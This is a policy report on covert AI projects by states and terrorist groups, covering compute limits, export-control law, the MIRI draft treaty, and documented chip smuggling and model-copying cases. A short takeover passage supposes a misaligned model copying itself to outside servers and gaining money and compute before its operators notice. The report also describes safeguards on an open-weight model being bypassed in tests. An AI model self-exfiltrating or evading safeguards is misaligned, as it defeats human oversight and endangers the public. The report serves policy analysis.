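# Covert AI projects by states and terrorist groups: the risks they add and how they could be detected

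## What is a covert AI project, and when would it be illegal?

In a covert artificial intelligence (AI) project, the owners develop AI while hiding the project's existence, scale or purpose from other states, regulators or the public. A defence ministry might hide a project to keep its plans from rivals. A company might do so because the project runs on chips the company could not lawfully import, and a terrorist group might do so because the police would otherwise stop it. Some owners break no law but hide the work because they expect sanctions or sabotage if others find out.

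Secrecy and illegality are therefore separate matters. As of December 2026, most AI law restricts what goes into a system, mainly chips, or how people use it. Hardly any law restricts building a powerful system in itself. Much of the writing on covert projects concerns agreements that researchers have proposed but no government has adopted.

### How developers build and run a model

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions or trillions of numbers that developers set through training rather than by hand. The developer starts with random weights, feeds in a stretch of text and has the model assign a probability to every possible next word. A program compares those probabilities with the word that came next, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights a tiny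 amount. After training on trillions of words, the model can write, program and reason. Developers usually then add post-training, in which they reward the model for good answers or finished tasks.

An automated process produces the weights, so nobody can edit a particular goal into the model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a main reason to doubt that developers can make very capable systems safe.

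Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model. People measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion word fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a 6 followed by 24 zeros. An Nvidia H100, which analysts use as a standard unit for counting chips, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, so a thousand of them would finish this training run in about ten weeks.

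Running the finished model takes far less computation than training it. The model uses about two operations per weight for each word it produces, and the training run in this example takes as much arithmetic as writing 30 trillion words. Anyone who steals the weights or downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use, can skip the training run.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI, uses the standard list of what an AI project needs: chips, algorithms and data. It treats most of the data problem as part of algorithms, because choosing and generating good data is itself a method. Knowledge of these methods is largely in people's heads. MIRI estimated that the top AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff, and that the group critical to the most advanced work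 was probably in the hundreds. It guessed that if the 500 most important researchers stopped, methods would improve at perhaps a third of the present pace. AI systems now do a growing share of that research, so an observer can learn less from counting human researchers than before.

Chips are the input that outsiders can most easily count. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, compute is necessary for advanced AI, physically detectable, possible to withhold, measurable, and produced by few companies, with TSMC in Taiwan making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Methods have almost none of these properties. A researcher can memorize a method and take it across a border, and developing a new one often takes little hardware. MIRI cites early research in which about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide.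 Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, by a factor of about three each year on the historical trend that Scher and colleagues use. Counting chips works best while this yearly reduction stays small.

### Four cases

A secret military programme can be lawful. States have long developed weapons in secret, and a government that uses money approved by its legislature to train a model on classified data in a guarded data centre generally has no legal duty to tell other governments. The programme may alarm them, but its secrecy alone gives them no legal grounds for complaint.

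A covert project may depend on illegally obtained inputs, such as chips exported without a licence or model weights that a hacker copied from a company's servers. The offence is in how the inputs were obtained, and often someone outside the project committed it in another country. For example, a laboratory could buy smuggled chips from a local reseller and use them to train a harmless translation model without breaking any local law.

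A project can also have a criminal purpose even if it obtains everything it uses legally. For example, a group could download an open-weight model, rent ordinary computers and adapt the model to help it make a biological weapon. Officials searching for missing chips would not find this group, because it doesn't use any.

A project may also breach an agreement to limit AI. Training a large enough model would then be the violation, whatever its purpose. No such agreement exists yet, but most research on detection is about this kind of breach. This research is called verification, which means the checks one party uses to gain confidence that another is keeping the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the violator is a well-resourced state, which is a much harder opponent than a smuggler.

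These cases overlap. A state laboratory that trains a weapons-design model on smuggled chips has illegal inputs and, very likely, an illegal purpose. A secret programme that is lawful now would become a breach if an agreement bound its government and the work continued, undeclared, above the agreed limits.

### What the law covers in December 2026

The United States restricts AI inputs more aggressively than any other country. Since 2022 exporters have needed a licence to ship the most powerful AI chips to China, and the US government refuses those licences by default, according to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) by C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. For years the controls applied to the chips themselves and largely ignored who used them remotely. *Diversion and resale*, published by the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, reported that Chinese customers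 were still generally free to rent computing power located outside China.

That changed in November, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule meant to stop buyers from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (see the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and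 Brazil, where the department sees a raised risk that chips will be sent on to other countries.

The department set the threshold for "significant" at 12 million points of total processing performance. One H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about fifteen days. A customer could therefore stay below the threshold and still train a sizeable model, though nothing near the largest. Morrison Foerster also report that the rule removed the export classification for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. US export law therefore no longer has dedicated controls on model weights, although it now has detailed controls on chips.

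Chinese law does not back up the American controls either. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, and it notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. Lawyers told the Financial Times that this holds only if someone has paid the border tariffs, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia AI chips worth 1bn smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Some purchases are even recorded in Chinese government procurement documents, where C4ADS found a contract under which a state-owned telecommunications institute obtained four A100s, a chip the US has restricted since October 2022. The US claims authority over resale abroad as well, but Chinese police have no such rule to enforce against a dealer in Shenzhen.

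The European Union regulates the model itself, but its rules restrict covert work only lightly. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer may contest this by showing that the model's actual capabilities do not warrant the label. The category remains in the consolidated text of July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*. Foo (2025), in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, lists the resulting obligations as evaluations, adversarial testing, risk mitigation, reports of serious incidents and protection against theft. A developer that meets them may train a model of any size.

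Two exclusions matter more here than the threshold. The Act does not apply to AI systems that are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether an army or a private contractor does the work. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that the boundary is less clear than it looks, because national security overlaps with public security and other EU law may still apply. The other exclusion covers research and development before release, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. On that reading, a laboratory that trains a model and never releases it has few obligations under the Act, and a covert project would normally fit that description.

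California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, comes closer to addressing covert projects. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send to the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models that they use only internally. Such a duty is rare, and it directly addresses the concern about capabilities that nobody outside the company knows of. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But it depends on companies reporting truthfully about themselves, and it cannot bind the Pentagon or a foreign government.

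An AI project's purpose can make it illegal under laws that predate modern AI. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its parties ever to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them. The convention does not mention AI, but a state that used a model to design a pathogen for hostile ends would still be developing a weapon. It is unclear from the text whether training the model would already count as "developing", before any laboratory work began. Suspected violations would be hard to confirm or rule out, because the convention has no inspectorate.

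For terrorists and criminals, the main legal instrument is UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 and binding on all UN members. It requires states to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to outlaw assisting or financing such attempts. An AI project with such an aim is therefore a crime in any country that has implemented the resolution. The resolution does not cover models built for fraud, hacking or propaganda, so groups that build them are subject only to ordinary criminal law.

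No treaty in force bans building powerful AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit how capable AI systems can be, and it does not cover national defence. A country could secretly train the most capable model in history without the training itself breaking an international obligation.

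### The MIRI draft agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed changing this by banning any AI system that takes more than an agreed amount of compute to develop. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, which has fifteen articles with commentary. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

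The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need to get approval and submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and inspectors could pause the run. Runs below 10²² FLOP would not be overseen. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which limits how far anyone could improve an existing model.

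Under the hardware rule, any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (16 H100-equivalents) would have to be not only registered but moved into a facility that international inspectors monitor. That much equipment cost about $500,000 at 2025 prices. Undeclared compute above that size would be a breach even if nobody had switched it on. The draft also provides that unauthorised AI development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so an inspector would have to prove how large the run was but not what its owners intended. A state caught cheating could face closer monitoring, sanctions or, as a last resort, force.

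The 16-chip figure reflects how long so few chips would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 16 H100s perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP a day and would need about two years (730 days, by MIRI's figure). MIRI thinks a run that long might be discovered, but concedes that clusters of this size probably cannot be monitored reliably. The same arithmetic shows how far the draft departs from existing law.

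| Training compute | Where the line comes from | What happens above it | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI draft | Approval and monitoring | About a week |
| 10²³ FLOP | MIRI draft, post-training only | Prohibition | About ten weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI draft | Prohibition | Two years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Extra safety duties | 20 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | Transparency duties | 200 years |

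The prohibition would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a tenth of the level at which European law applies extra rules and a hundredth of California's threshold. It would have covered models that were already public when MIRI wrote, including DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One reader of MIRI's explanation objected that governments would dismiss a limit so far below anything they now regard as advanced. MIRI replied that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system takes, and that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake. This is a good argument for caution but a weaker one for 10²⁴ in particular, since the same uncertainty would support 10²³ or 10²⁵. MIRI acknowledges that its numbers are guesses for negotiators to revise.

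A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now will take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could reach it without any oversight of the training run. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training as well as training itself. This restriction on research is the draft's most intrusive provision and probably the hardest to verify, because the innovation figures suggest that much of the research fits on a cluster small enough to fall outside the hardware rule. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for any of these measures.

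### Takeover and misuse

The draft is mainly a response to the danger of AI takeover, in which an AI system gains power that humans cannot take back. Arguments about this danger usually involve misaligned AI, a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. For example, a hidden laboratory might use its model to design a successor. If the model had picked up an aim of its own in training, it could copy itself to servers outside the building and gain access to money and computers before the people running the project noticed, and they too would lose control.

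Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm while keeping it under their control. For example, a terrorist group might take an open-weight model, train away its safeguards and use it to help plan the release of a pathogen. Officials would also be misusing AI if they used a secret hacking model against their own country's institutions to seize power, even if every chip they used was licensed.

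## What illegal or secret AI activity has been documented so far?

Chip smuggling to China has left far more public evidence than any other covert AI activity. Some smugglers have pleaded guilty, prosecutors have charged others, and dealers have talked to reporters about their stock. The guilty pleas are stronger evidence than the charges, which are only allegations. Any estimate of the whole trade depends on guesses about undetected smuggling. There is less evidence of model theft, and no solid public evidence of a state secretly building a model to rival the most capable known ones.

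### How many chips have smugglers moved to China?

Nobody has counted the chips smuggled into China, but Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate approached the total in two ways. One used cases of chips being diverted outside China, and the other used the market where dealers resell them. Both methods estimate the same total because a smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China.

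The diversion model starts from twelve alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, the smallest involving a student with six chips. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, since many of the chips are faster than an H100. Two cases, involving the American server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of that computing power. Only one of the twelve cases, a shipment of 1,776 H100s, has a plea deal that Epoch cites as evidence that the chips reached China.

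Epoch therefore lowers the alleged figures. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers in question reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of the chips apparently missing from Megaspeed did. It subtracts roughly another fifth to account for inaccurate reporting in general.

Epoch then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that journalists and officials have detected about 25% of diverted compute, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch expects a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler also learn about earlier shipments.

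A rough calculation by hand, using the midpoint of each assumption, leaves about 190,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents. Discounting for bad reporting lowers that to about 150,000. If that detected amount is a quarter of the total, the total is about 600,000. Epoch instead ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for every uncertain input, and got a median of 530,000 with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that spread comes from the detection rate. Dividing 150,000 by a rate of 80% gives about 190,000, while a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million. Epoch gives the plausible range as 10–80% in its main text but 10–60% in a footnote, and concedes that it can't tell from the evidence which end is closer to the truth.

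For the resale model, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 dealers for that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It allowed for much larger sellers from April to July 2025, when the United States had also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls. One dealer sold almost $400 million of chips in those months, according to the Financial Times. Epoch guessed that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers and scaled up its figure to include the rest, which gave a median estimate of 700,000.

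The combined estimate from the two models, with more weight on diversion, has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025 and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and about a third of China's. At the upper end of the interval, most of China's AI compute would be contraband.

The combined interval is narrower than that of either model, but this is little reason to trust the estimate more. Averaging random draws from the two models narrows the range as if their errors were unrelated, when several of the same cases feed both. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, compared with Epoch's 169,000. The similarity adds little support because Epoch took much of its resale model from that earlier work. Even without this modelling, there is evidence that smuggling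 is large, since the reported cases alone, if true, equal about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send Supermicro servers to China without a licence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, then had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China. The group allegedly showed the manufacturer's auditors thousands of non-working replicas and later prepared some of them for a US government inspection.

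The company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, a figure often misreported as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went on to China, but they have valued only the shipments made between late April and mid-May 2025, at $510 million or more.

One of the three defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a "fixer", pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Of the other two, Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager in Taiwan, had not appeared in court by the time of Sun's plea, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and has said that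 its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

### The Megaspeed case

Epoch counts about 50,000 of the Nvidia processors that Megaspeed imported as possibly diverted. It relied on Bloomberg's reporting that the company had imported at least 136,000 by November 2025, but that Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's sites showed equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The missing processors might instead have been in storage, in transit or at a site not in the catalogue, so Epoch's lower bound for this case is zero.

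Other evidence is suggestive but has the same weakness. According to Tom's Hardware, US inspectors who visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in late 2024 found servers still sealed in their crates. This could mean that the company planned to re-export them or that its building was behind schedule. Reporters also found two employees in the Singapore office who did not know what their company was doing.

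The US government has acted on the suspicion without claiming to have proved it. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal inquiry. On 17 November, the two departments took the unusual step of describing an open case, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). A week later Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so exporters now need a licence to sell them anything covered by US export rules and should expect a refusal. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the legal ground was a "significant risk" of diversion and that Commerce did not claim in the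 rule that any diversion took place. Bot Mutiny found no report of charges against the company.

Singapore is running its own investigation. The prime minister said police questioned Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, and released her because they had "no basis for further prosecution" (The News International, 2026, *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, as does Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary Apex went onto the list on the same day. Alibaba says that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and that it will fight the decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*).

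### Smaller routes and other prosecutions

C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for evidence of smuggling, and describes three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. First, universities and research institutes buy some directly, often as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS found at least 56 such chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. Second, traders send chips through third countries. C4ADS identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Third, some chips go through importers with unclear ownership. The example is again Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

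The first two routes together account for about $15 million, far less than the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents name and believes the true volume is much larger, so its work is better evidence of the routes chips take than of the total volume.

Prosecutors keep bringing new cases. There have been six investigations and 17 defendants under the present US administration, according to the joint statement on Megaspeed reported in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, from the U.S. Department of Justice, describes an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips in California and ship them to China through Thailand. In another US case, prosecutors accuse a California man of sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

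In a case separate from its Megaspeed inquiry, Singapore is also prosecuting companies and individuals for allegedly making false statements when buying servers. The servers went on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. Four companies faced charges in July (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). In November prosecutors charged a fifth individual, and the case now covers 917 servers (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). A conviction would show that the buyers lied, but not necessarily where the chips ended up.

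What counts as smuggling also changes with policy. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the practice of by default refusing licences to export the H200 and weaker chips to China, and introduced case-by-case review. A Chinese company might now be able to buy under licence a chip that it could previously have bought only from a smuggler. Epoch thinks looser rules and the recent prosecutions may both reduce smuggling, though it has no data for 2026.

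### Renting restricted chips abroad

Epoch's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies use outside China. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) collects the main examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, trained financial and scientific AI systems on about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in other Southeast Asian data centres, and Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. Epoch counts a B200 as about two and a half H100s, so the Tencent deal alone covers the equivalent of nearly 40,000 H100s.

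These rentals were legal when Tan wrote in May, even for chips inside the United States. Under the rule of November 2026, exporters who supply such data centres need a licence once the compute reaches a set threshold. INF Tech's chips, if they are comparable to B200s, would come to more than seven times that threshold. But the rule applies when chips are exported, and it seems to do much less about those already in place. Tan notes that many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have contracts lasting five to seven years.

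Renting chips abroad can look clandestine even when it breaks no law. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune (2025). No chips crossed a border in this account, so a count of smuggled hardware would not include this case.

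A state that wanted real secrecy would have reason to avoid this route. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but they are technically able to, and US law lets intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners from American providers. Tan suspects this is why Chinese companies prefer data centres outside the United States.

### Stolen secrets and copied models

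The most firmly established case of theft is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while building ties with technology companies in China. The files described how to build and run the infrastructure for training large models and would have saved a competitor time, but they did not include a model.

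Companies can also copy much of what a model does without stealing anything from its developer's servers. In a method called distillation, they send the model a large number of questions and train their own model on the answers. The copy imitates the original's behaviour but has different weights. In April 2025, US congressional investigators alleged that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had extracted capabilities from American models and trained on restricted Nvidia chips. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

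These claims are specific, and Anthropic is well placed to see traffic on its own service. But it competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. Using false accounts breaks a provider's terms, but it is much less clear whether distillation is also a crime. All three accused companies publish models that anyone can download, so even if the accusations are true, they hid their method but not the existence of their projects.

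No company or government appears to have confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of a leading closed model. Such a theft would matter more than the other cases here, because the thief could run the model without paying to train it. The theft might also be harder to notice than missing servers, since the owner would still have the original weights.

### Is there a hidden state project at the frontier?

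None of these cases leads to a government laboratory secretly training a model to rival the best known ones. The closest thing to a direct link between the smuggling cases and the Chinese state is a reported allegation, mentioned in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026), that Alice Huang is a spy for Beijing. China denies it, and the Justice Department had not reached that conclusion by mid-November, according to 黃. Even if true, the allegation would not show where any chips went.

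Ordinary business demand is enough to explain the volume of smuggling, so the volume is not evidence of a secret programme. Chinese companies want chips that they cannot legally import, and dealers told reporters about customers who ordered two or three hundred at a time. One broker arranged a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances. A total of 660,000 H100-equivalents could be spread over hundreds of such buyers, and Epoch's method does not show whether anyone has gathered a large share of them in one place.

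Military buyers are closer to what people fear, but they do much of their purchasing openly. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found the armed forces still acquiring restricted Nvidia chips years after the controls began. Many of the notices named the chips and appeared on official procurement channels. The universities in C4ADS's records, however, used their academic status to justify imports and obscured their ties to military and intelligence bodies, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). These findings are good evidence that Chinese military institutions want American chips, but 56 chips are far too few for a frontier project.

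The lack of public evidence does not rule out a hidden project either. Most of what is known comes from export enforcement and from journalists who followed smuggled goods, and a state could avoid both by using chips it bought legally or made at home. On Epoch's median estimate, such chips provide about two-thirds of China's compute. Intelligence agencies may also know of projects they have not disclosed. Even ordinary cases take time to become public, and Epoch notes a long gap between the US government's hold on shipments in the Supermicro case and the public indictment. American export investigators looking for chips in China would also miss a secret American project, or one in a third country that may import the chips freely.

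The more likely a hidden project would be to come to light, the more the lack of evidence counts against its existence. Suppose someone initially puts the probability of such a project at 50%. If it would have had a 25% chance of becoming public by now, the lack of evidence lowers that probability only to 43%. With an 80% chance of exposure, it falls to 17%. Both exposure rates come from Epoch's work on smuggling, and nobody has measured the rate for secret laboratories. A very large laboratory would need many chips, a lot of electricity and a large staff, so it would probably be easier to notice than a typical smuggling ring, but a small one might not be.

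## What could a terrorist or criminal group do with AI it built, stole or downloaded?

A terrorist or criminal group has little reason to build its own AI model. Companies now publish models that anyone can download, and these are only a few months behind the best commercial ones. A group would gain most from using AI for computer work such as hacking, fraud and propaganda. AI helps less with biological and chemical weapons, because much of that work is manual and requires materials that are hard to get.

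### Four routes to a capable model

| Route | Money | People and skill | Where others could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model from scratch | Tens of millions of dollars or more | A research team and data-centre engineers | Chip purchases, power use, recruitment |
| Steal a model's weights | Perhaps $1 million, plus hardware to run the model | About ten skilled hackers, or an insider | The developer's own network |
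| Adapt an open-weight model | From a few dollars to about $600,000 | One competent engineer | Rented servers, then whatever the group does offline |
| Misuse a commercial service | A subscription | Ordinary computer skills | The provider's monitoring |

Training a model from scratch is the hardest route. A thousand H100 chips could repeat the training run of DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, in about 46 days. At the 2025 price that MIRI used for its 16-chip limit, the chips would cost about $31 million, which a rich criminal organisation could afford. But this estimate holds only if the run works first time and the group already has the data and methods. Developers normally go through many experiments and failed runs first.

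The Chinese company Z.ai gives a more realistic idea of what it takes to build a strong model. According to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in 2019, and it had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $7 billion when it went public in January 2026. Its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, but it still lagged behind the best American models. A hidden group would have to match seven years of such work without advertising for staff. The cost of training a model with any given capability falls quickly, but by the time a group could afford to train one as good as DeepSeek's R1, it could download a much better one for free.

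Stealing a model's weights takes fewer people than building a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in the middle of five classes of attacker, alongside leading criminal hacking groups. It models that class as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The developer has the best chance of noticing a theft, because the thieves have to get into its network and copy out a very large file. Even a successful thief would gain only a temporary advantage, because open-weight models would probably catch up within months.

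For a group that downloads an open-weight model, the main expense is hardware, and larger models need more of it. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1,500 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the group would need at least 19 of them, costing about $600,000. Smaller models need much less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

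Renting is cheaper still. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated what one long simulated cyberattack would cost at advertised prices. The estimate was $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the closed models used for comparison. But a group that rents has to use a company that keeps billing records and may look at what its customers do.

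Commercial services are the easiest for a group to use, but they also leave it the most exposed, because the provider can monitor conversations, block requests, ban users and withdraw a model. The provider can also reserve its most dangerous capabilities for customers it has vetted. OpenAI does this with the version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer hacking requests, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model permanently loses all these options when it releases the model.

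### How far behind are open-weight models?

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to take an open-weight model's test score and look up when a closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on a broad index of abilities, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

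The lag seems to be longer for hacking. In October, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Part of the difference from Raschka's figure may be timing, since Moonshot did not publish Kimi's weights until 4 November. AISI has since tested Kimi on three new simulated networks, where it performed about as well as a closed model from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). That makes the lag about five months. In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

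All these figures compare models that the public can use. Companies may have stronger models they haven't released, so the gap to the most advanced models could be larger. For a defender, the capability of downloadable models matters more than how far they lag. If closed models become dangerous and the lag stays at five months, dangerous models will be free to download five months later.

The developer's last chance to intervene comes just before release. In August Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The extra work seems to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100%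 of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the nonprofit SaferAI also found weak safeguards in the previous model, GLM-5.2. The model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

One safeguard might still work after a model is released. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October and found it effective, but further training may restore the missing knowledge.

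Restricting access to a closed model gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities, which is useful even when that time is short. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to Fasano and colleagues, others had comparable models about five months after Mythos was announced. Uren (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that restrictions on closed models no longer serve a purpose.

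### What have terrorists done with AI so far?

Most of the documented use is propaganda. Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned of "unprecedented levels" of AI-generated propaganda in its 2025 terrorism report, which covers 2024, according to Bielby's *Europol warns of online cult communities and ‘unprecedented levels’ of AI-generated propaganda*. Europol also saw AI opening new possibilities for recruitment, financing and methods of operation, according to eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025*. World Border Congress reports that Europol has described terrorists experimenting with synthetic audio and video and with multilingual messages. These uses don't require a hidden project or a particularly good model.

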